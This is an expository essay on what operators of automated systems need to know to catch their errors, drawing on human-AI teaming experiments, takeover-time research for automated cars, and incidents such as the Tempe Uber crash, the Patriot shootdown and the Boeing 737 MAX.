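An operator's knowledge of a system's errors can go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about them.

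To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues ran the same game for 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. Teams improved when the update introduced no new errors, but when it introduced new ones, they scored lower than they would have with the old Marvin, because the workers had to relearn when Marvin made mistakes.

They also measured how often ordinary retraining causes this problem. Their compatibility score is

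cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

Bansal and colleagues trained one version of a model on 200 examples and another on 5,000. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, the second version was better overall but failed on 60% of the cases that the first had got right, giving it a compatibility score of 40%. The jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is large, so a routine update might change less. They suggest penalising new errors during training, and found that developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain point, increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more.

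An operator therefore needs to know which cases an update has made worse. Telling the operator only that accuracy has improved may do harm, because it encourages them to trust the system more in every case, including those where it has started to fail.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Operators of real systems cannot always learn by trial and error, because the errors may be rare or dangerous. Mozannar and colleagues tried to teach people in advance when to rely on a traffic-light detector. Their software looked for groups of road images in which people relied on the detector too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Participants then practised on an example from each group, learned whether they and the detector had been right, and read the group's description.

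About 50 people took part in each condition, and each person judged 20 images. Mozannar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the language model GPT-3.5 as the AI and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Road images | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
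| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after teaching | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, advice on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Person with AI, teaching and advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Person with AI, simpler teaching | 80.4 | not tested |

On the road images, teaching raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over having only the AI's help, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). The other aids, including on-screen advice to use or ignore the AI and teaching with examples but no descriptions, made no significant difference. There is too little evidence to conclude that the descriptions made the teaching work, because the two kinds of teaching differed by only 2.2 points and each figure is uncertain by more than a point.

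On the MMLU questions, teaching had no effect, and people who received only the on-screen advice scored about 5 points lower, though the difference was not significant after correction. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the people that there was little to gain, and that its written explanations often already showed when it was unsure.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the simpler approach of telling people how accurate an AI was on the type of case in front of them. The researchers recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds, with 25 people for each combination of task and condition. They used a mock AI whose errors they controlled. It was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another.

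People who had the AI and the descriptions did better than people with no AI at identifying reviews and birds, but not satellite images, which unaided people already identified correctly about 90% of the time. The descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with having the AI alone.

When people had to tell two kinds of woodpecker apart, those who saw only the AI's answers did worse than those with no AI, and adding the descriptions removed this harm. With reviews, people did no better on the cases the descriptions covered. For example, the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review is either truthful or fake, people could have been right 80% of the time on these by reversing the AI's answer, but apparently they did not. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions did not make clear enough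 whether people should override the AI.

In more recent work, Stringham and colleagues suggest that the disappointing MMLU result was partly due to how it was measured, since a person may correctly recognise that the AI will fail on a question and still be unable to answer it. They reused Mozannar's questions and descriptions but asked people whether they would use the AI for each question. Of 20 participants, 18 became better at predicting the AI's failures after the teaching, and the average effect was large. However, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and there was no control group. Everyone also saw the same questions before and after the teaching, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about them a second time.

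Stringham and colleagues also found that the material used to teach people about an AI's weaknesses can be inaccurate. They knew from the data which subjects the AI was bad at, and tested how well automatic methods described those weaknesses, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method of Mozannar and colleagues scored 3.25 at best. Giving another language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often scored close to 4. People who learn from a poor description may fail because the description is wrong, even if the AI's errors follow a pattern.

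Operators could also learn about the system's mistakes during the work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as they go along, as well as in a summary beforehand. Cabrera's experiment gives some support for this, since people who saw descriptions of reviews and birds became more accurate over the session. The on-screen advice in Mozannar's experiments did not help, but it told people what to do instead of showing them the AI's record.

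People who watch a system fail may not act on where it fails. AI systems can be uneven, failing at tasks that people find easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. The average bid fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five, but bids did not differ significantly between errors on the simplest diagrams and errors on the most complex. The experiment measured what people would pay, so participants may have noticed the pattern without caring about it.

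### The Patriot crew and the British jet

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. They relied on how an object was flying and whether it answered a signal used to identify friendly aircraft, so a friendly jet could be classified as a missile if its equipment failed to answer.

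The inquiry also found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. They knew what the classification meant and how to respond to it, but apparently didn't know how easily a friendly aircraft could trigger it.

Broad criteria miss fewer missiles but produce more false alarms. That may be a reasonable choice for a battery that a single missed missile could destroy, but it leaves the crew to catch the false alarms. To do that, they would have needed to know what a false alarm typically looks like and what other information could expose one.

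In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) include the Patriot among four air defence systems whose failures brought down civilian or military aircraft. They argue that operators need a functional understanding of how such a system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, such as problems classifying what the radar is tracking. They argue that operators must also understand the situation around them and be able to question the system's decisions. Bode and Watts regard stringent training as necessary but "not a panacea", because the speed and complexity of these systems can leave operators unable to deliberate. Knowing more about false alarms would have given the Patriot crew a reason to hesitate, but they would still have had to check the classification while an apparent missile approached.

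### When knowing the pattern does not help

Knowing where a system makes mistakes helps an operator only if the errors follow a pattern and the operator can both recognize the cases that fit it and handle them better than the system does.

If the 48 misses in the invented example were spread evenly over day and night, an operator who rechecked the night images would find about 10 of them, no more than by rechecking the same number of images at random. Better systems may have fewer patterns of error for an operator to learn. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills at which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two older models and another way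 of sorting the problems might have revealed more patterns. But if the tendency is general, an operator of a very reliable system would have little idea where to look for its few errors.

Operators can't always use a real pattern in a system's mistakes, because they may not be able to see when it applies. The traffic-light detector did worst on images with one to four lights, but anyone who can see that an image has one to four lights already knows the answer. Operators can also misapply the patterns they do see. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, people became worse at predicting the AI's failures in four subjects. For questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched the questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply.

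Whether the operator can do better than the system depends partly on what information they have that the system lacks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's. The most accurate choice may be the person alone, the AI alone or the two together, depending on how capable the AI is and how much their evidence overlaps. Someone who rechecks a dark image on a screen has much the same evidence as the detector and may miss the same pedestrian. A driver on the road may have more evidence, such as a memory of a school around the next corner.

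Operators who cannot see better than the system may still be able to act on the pattern of its mistakes beforehand, for example by using the automation only during the day.

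## Knowing how much time there is to take over

A driver who knows what a car tends to miss can still crash if there is no time to act. The problem is most obvious in a car that drives itself until it reaches a limit and then signals the driver, who may be watching a film, to take over.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the car sounds an alert because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. The driver has to notice the alert, look up, grasp what is happening, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then steady the car. These steps can overlap. For example, the driver may reach for the wheel before working out why they need to take over.

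*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually take this input to begin when the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its range. The measure leaves out what the driver does next, so a driver who jerks the wheel after two seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirrors and changes lanes smoothly after four.

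The time budget is how long the design gives the driver to take over. Researchers usually measure it to the moment the car would reach an obstacle, such as a lorry, at its present speed. This overstates the time available, because the driver has to start braking well before then.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres per second. If it brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is

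speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 36.1² ÷ 14 ≈ 93 m.

If the car detects the lorry 200 metres ahead and alerts the driver at once, the time left to respond is

(200 − 93) ÷ 36.1 ≈ 3 seconds.

A driver who brakes half as hard needs 186 metres to stop and has only about 0.4 seconds to respond. To give the driver a full 10 seconds before firm braking must start, the car would have to raise the alert at a distance of

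10 × 36.1 + 93 ≈ 454 m.

A car travelling at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds. The long-range radar on the test car in the 2018 Tempe crash reached up to 180 metres, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A car with similar sensors could give 10 seconds' notice of something it knows about in advance, such as the end of its mapped route, but not of an unexpected lorry at motorway speed. It would have to brake for the lorry by itself or rely on a very quick driver.

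A driver needs to know the time budget only if the design makes them responsible for meeting it. The figure matters little if the car can bring itself to a safe stop when nobody responds. But if the car hands over control when time runs out, then before any alert the driver needs to know roughly how long they will have, while they can still decide not to pick up a phone or close their eyes.

### What makes drivers slower

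Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time (seconds) |
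|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic around* | +0.49 |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| Car makes a request, instead of leaving the driver to notice | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
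| Audible request instead of a purely visual one* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen. One reason is that moving the arms back to the controls can take longer than noticing the takeover request and understanding it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not be allowed to use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

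They found no consistent effect of age. This is surprising because people's reactions slow with age, but older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or paying less attention to other tasks.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, because they use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. Takeover time therefore depends partly on what drivers choose to do, and an average of 2.72 seconds doesn't mean that people can't respond faster.

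Practice seems to help a lot, but the gain of one second came from people who took over twice in the same session or repeated a scenario in a later session. A driver who has to take over only twice a year may get little of this benefit. In many of the experiments, each person took over several times, so the overall average probably understates how long a first takeover takes.

Average takeover time is also a poor guide to safety, since the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Some experiments left out people who never responded, and nearly all took place in simulators. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot determine a safe time budget from their analysis.

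Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. That speed may not be typical, because many of these drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so they could skip the first steps of a takeover.

The situation outside the car also affects how long drivers take to respond. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A driver who took 3.52 seconds to respond to the lorry 200 metres ahead would start braking too late to stop.

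### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Most people can touch the controls much sooner than that, but Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers with 7 seconds still understood the situation poorly. With even less time, drivers may respond quickly but brake or steer too hard.

Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments whose researchers suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. These eight experiments suggest that more time helped within the range tested, but they don't show how much is enough.

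Wu and colleagues (2024) tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively, and the suggested budget was 15 seconds. Takeover time is measured only until the driver touches the controls, which happened after about three seconds even when drivers had 15, so most of the extra time came after the measurement ended. Across the experiments that reported takeover times, the suggested budget exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. A driver who learns that people "take over in under three seconds" could easily conclude that three seconds is enough.

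More time is not always better, because drivers who get a request long before anything is visibly wrong may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. Wan and Wu tested lead times of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, but the older drivers in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use, and some of them conflict. Braking sharply, for example, leaves more time before a possible collision but can make the driver uncomfortable.

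Liang and colleagues favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, set by predicting how long the driver will need and adding extra time. If cars worked this way, drivers would have no single figure to learn, but they would need to know the shortest notice they might get.

### Two kinds of UN rules

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that draws up vehicle rules shared by many countries. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car and may issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over.

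The original version of UN R157, in force since January 2021, applied to highway driving at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of the rule's versions. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. According to the same record, it also added provisions on lane changes and on minimal-risk manoeuvres, which are the car's fallback actions, such as stopping.

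The higher speed makes timely warnings much harder to give. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, so it can give the driver 10 seconds' notice if it detects a lorry just under 190 metres away. At 130 km/h, it has to detect the lorry from the 454 metres calculated above. That is more than twice as far, even though the driver's task sounds the same.

UNECE explains that Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to turn off any built-in display the driver is using for other activities as soon as it issues a transition demand. This should help drivers notice the request to take over and look up, even if they know nothing about the system. The requirement doesn't address handheld phones, which are the larger cause of delay in the experiments.

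Regulation No. 171 covers a different kind of system. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2024), from which it came, calls these "Driver Control Assistance Systems". They assist a driver who remains in control, and the car needs constant supervision, so the driver should not wait for a request to take over. Someone used to a car that lets them look away until it makes such a request may find that this one steers and brakes in much the same way, but they can no longer look away just because it hasn't made a request.

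### The Tempe crash

The operator of the car in Tempe was also supposed to watch the road constantly. Uber was testing its own automated driving system in a Volvo. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with one operator on board. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The street was lit, and nothing blocked the operator's view of her.

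The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the end, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | The operator had just looked down |
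| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane | The car came out of a bend |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between standing still and travelling along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The car planned to steer around her |
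| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path | The car began to suppress braking; the operator looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | The alert sounded, and the car prepared to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator turned the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, which made its movement harder to predict. The software also assumed that unknown objects were standing still and that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would usually travel along it. The designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had consistently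 classified them as a pedestrian.

When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the system allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second in such an emergency, without alerting the operator, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

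Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be somewhat optimistic.

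### What the operator could have done

The operator streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding. That would probably have been enough for someone already watching the road, who would not have had to notice an alert or look up first.

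Knowing more about the detector could have given her reasons to watch more closely. If she had known that the software had trouble predicting the paths of people who crossed away from a crosswalk, she could have paid more attention to the median, where a brick pattern looked like a path. If she had known that the car could suppress braking for a second without warning her, she would have known that silence didn't mean the car had detected no danger. She needed to know that the car might fail to brake for someone it had been tracking for several seconds, but not how the software stored an object's earlier positions.

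However, lack of knowledge doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Her training had lasted three weeks. Uber's programme covered the system's limitations and included practice with pedestrian dummies, some crossing away from crosswalks. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB concluded that her knowledge of how the system worked was not a factor in the crash.

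If she had fully appreciated that the car might neither warn her nor brake hard, she might still have put the phone away. But the job of Uber's operators was largely to watch for the system's failures, and Uber already forbade phones and told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and their foot above the brake. Although it seldom checked, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

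The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. It notes that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and become more likely to miss them as the system improves. An operator can believe that the car may fail and still stop watching for failures after dozens of trips on the same road.

### Why knowing about the deadline is not enough

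An earlier alert might not have prevented the collision either. In Volvo's simulation, the collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a driver who is looking away from the road and hears an urgent alert takes about 2.2 seconds on average to respond in a highly automated car, and about 1.6 seconds in a partially automated one. At 44 mph, even the faster of these drivers would have started braking only about 17 metres from the woman, and the car needed about 22 metres to stop with the hardest braking the road allowed. The driver could not have stopped in time, but might have steered around her or hit her at a lower speed.

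Such a driver could not react within one second even if told to. The instruction might remove some deliberate delay, such as finishing a text message, but the driver would still have to look up, make sense of the scene and move. Knowing that there is little time to take over is useful mainly because it gives the driver a reason to keep watching, or the designer a reason not to give a person the job.

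Knowing how much time there is to take over matters for deciding who is to blame. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the person who takes the blame to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming that person can draw attention away from whoever designed the system. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that people are less blameworthy for an accident if they had no fair opportunity to meet their obligations. It also points out that a design can formally give a person control of a task that is beyond human cognitive ability.

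If a car lets its driver watch a film and then gives them three seconds to avoid a lorry, there is a strong case that the driver is in a moral crumple zone. Knowing in advance that they would have only three seconds would not weaken that case much, unless the driver could also have refused the role or had been told to keep watching the road.

The Tempe operator's case is less clear. She was well rested and trained, could have seen the woman in time, and broke a rule she had reason to take seriously. She had a fair opportunity to put the phone away, but it is less obvious that she or anyone else had a fair opportunity to stay alert for a whole shift of watching a car that almost always drove correctly. If Sterz and colleagues are right, a job that dull may have left her without the self-control that oversight requires.

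The NTSB, which does not assign blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, so she had no colleague in the car to watch the road or perhaps object to the phone.

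We can hold the operator responsible for watching television and also hold Uber responsible for making her attention the main protection in an emergency. Uber later changed the software to brake without waiting and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised system started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian without the operator's help.

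## When inner workings and training data matter

The operator of the Tempe car needed to know that it might not brake for someone it was tracking, but not how its software stored that person's earlier positions. Both facts concern the same weakness at different levels of detail.

### Levels of description

An engineer could describe a car's automatic braking by:

- its purpose, which is to prevent collisions;
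- the priorities it has to balance, such as avoiding crashes and avoiding needless braking;
- its functions, such as detecting objects and predicting where they will go;
- the parts that carry out those functions, such as the radar, the cameras and the software;
- the physical details, such as where each camera sits and what signal it sends.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this kind of arrangement an abstraction hierarchy. Looking further down the list shows how the car does something, and looking further up shows why.

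The level of a fact doesn't settle whether an operator needs it. The lower levels contain more detail, but much of it is useless to a driver, who can do nothing with the voltage of a camera signal. A driver may still need the occasional low-level fact. If the braking depends on a camera behind the windscreen, a driver who knows this has a reason to clear the ice off that part of the glass.

### Learning how a device works

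*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) notes two equally strong intuitions. One is that knowing how a device works must help people operate it. The other is that it probably doesn't, since almost everyone can make a phone call without understanding the telephone network.

An experiment used a control panel with a switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, including eight for dealing with malfunctions. Half only memorised the procedures, while the other half first studied a diagram that presented the device as the controls of a weapon on the starship Enterprise. The diagram showed how power flowed from the ship through a booster and one of two storage units to the weapon.

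People who had studied the diagram took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 for the others. They responded correctly in 80% of the tests, compared with 67% for the others. A week later, they took available shortcuts 48% of the time, compared with 16% for the others.

People needed 1,141 seconds to acquire this knowledge, which saved about 760 seconds of training. It also made it more common for people to make the mistake of concluding that the device was broken without pressing the button to find out. Those who had studied the diagram did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 times in the other group. They also did not always use what they knew. In one malfunction, a lit indicator meant that the weapon itself had failed, so there was no point in trying the second storage unit. People could work this out from the diagram, but a week later only 11% of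 those who had studied it responded correctly.

In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) tested which part of the explanation had helped. This time, 30 people had to work out for themselves how to make the light flash in ten situations.

| What people learned beforehand | People | Average number of actions tried |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the device works | 5 | 24.3 |
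| The science-fiction story and its invented physics | 5 | 17.7 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, with neutral names | 10 | 6.3 |
| How the controls connect to the parts, with the story | 10 | 6.3 |

The text on invented physics was about as long as the others and covered antimatter and energy storage in "energon rings". It described the main components but not which control affected which component. People who read it tried fewer actions than people who learned nothing, but the text had no statistically significant effect, and the groups were tiny. Knowing what was connected to what clearly helped, because people could then work out which control to use.

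The panel had only a few parts and always behaved the same way. A neural network can have billions of numerical weights, and no operator can trace a wrong answer through them the way one can trace power from a switch to a light. But an AI system also includes sensors, controls and automatic responses, and an operator can learn how those are connected.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A connection of this kind became vital on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. A software function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the plane seemed to be pitched too high. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, and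 both planes crashed, killing everyone on board.

The pilots needed to know that one bad sensor could make the plane repeatedly push its nose down, and that they could stop this by switching off the motor that moved the tail. They did not need to know the sensor's voltage or the code that read it.

Pilots already had a procedure for a tail motor that runs when it shouldn't, and it would have stopped MCAS whatever the cause, so one could argue that they needed only the second fact. But the problem was hard to recognise as one the procedure covered, because MCAS kept stopping and starting and the faulty sensor set off other warnings at the same time.

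Knowing about MCAS did not guarantee a recovery either. Boeing had told airlines about it before the second crash, and the crew switched the motor off, but they could not adjust the tail by hand.

### Seeing inside a model

The 737 MAX pilots lacked a fact about their machine, but other operators have plenty of such facts available. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw how it reached that prediction, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same apartments, with the same predictions for all but one.

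The test of error detection used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so it added $700,000 for the two extra ones, although few buyers would pay that much for them in a one-bedroom home. People who could see the $350,000 figure had more information for spotting the error, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those of people who saw only the prediction.

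People who could see inside a model that used only two features were the best at guessing what it would predict. An operator can therefore be good at predicting a system's output but still bad at noticing when it is wrong.

A second experiment, with lower prices, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing inside it no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing inside it no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

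The researchers had used the same numbers to see that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and they chose the strange apartments for that reason. But they were looking for failures and had time to do it, while participants were trying to price an apartment. This suggests a division of labour in which developers study the model's inner workings and warn the operator about the cases in which it fails.

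### What explanations do to accuracy

Many systems give a reason for each answer instead of showing people the whole model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a weakness in earlier experiments that seemed to show that such explanations help. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their results. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone, at 87%.

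Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a beer review was positive. Unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words behind the answer reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on book reviews or logic questions either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

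*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an operator who has to catch mistakes may gain more from knowing the job well than from knowing the software.

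More recent experiments point the same way. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. They accepted its correct answers more often, 74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%, but overrode its wrong answers less often, 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. Their overall accuracy was

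0.75 × 74.7 + 0.25 × 35.8 ≈ 65.0%,

compared with 62.8% for people who saw only the final answer. That small gain was not statistically significant, and it depended on the AI being right most of the time. Had people behaved in the same way with an AI that was right only half the time, seeing the separate conclusions would have lowered their accuracy slightly, from 55.9% to 55.3%. In both groups, people would have done better to accept every answer.

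The damage occurred when the two conclusions agreed. People then overrode only 25% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see that the conclusions matched. They apparently took the agreement as confirmation, but the AI was no more accurate when the conclusions agreed than when they didn't. Both conclusions came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Written explanations also raised accuracy in this experiment by making people follow the AI more, without making them better at spotting its errors.

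Explanations in fluent prose have similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted facts such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding a written explanation to a language model's prediction made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make them more accurate.

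Some language models also display a "reasoning trace", text that sets out steps towards the answer. The trace may not faithfully reflect what the model computed, even though it looks like a view of the model's inner workings. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such traces made people who could not check an answer more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read reasoning with planted errors. Those who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice.

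Most of these experiments used members of the public and short tasks, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the kind of help people need depends on the task. An explanation may be more useful to someone who can check it against the case. For example, a buyer who asked whether this apartment needed three bathrooms could have spotted the price model's mistake from how it treated them. But there is little evidence that, in general, people who see more of a system's reasoning catch more of its errors.

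### What the training data contained

Knowing the amount of training data rarely helps an operator decide what to do. More data usually makes a model better on average, but it can introduce new errors, as it did in the retrained model of hospital deaths.

Knowing what the training data contained can be more useful. Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. If most of the collapsed lungs in the training images already had a drain beside them, the program may have learned to look for the tube, much as the classifier that confused huskies with wolves learned to look for snow. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who need it most.

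Here are some invented results for 1,000 X-rays that do show a collapsed lung:

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Found by the program | 784 | 120 | 904 |
| Share found | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |

A doctor who knows the failure rate in the last row doesn't also need to know what was in the training data. The measured rate is more direct evidence of how often the program fails, and it would still hold if the program failed for some other reason. Doubling the number of training images might not lower the rate if nearly all the new ones also showed drains.

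The contents of the training data matter most when nobody has measured the failure rate well. A group that is scarce in the training data is often scarce in the test data as well. A program that finds the collapsed lung in all ten untreated patients in a test could still miss a quarter of such patients. If its true error rate is e, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰, which is about 5% when e is 26%. With 300 untreated patients and no misses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. A doctor who has only the smaller test has good reason to care that the training data contained few untreated patients.

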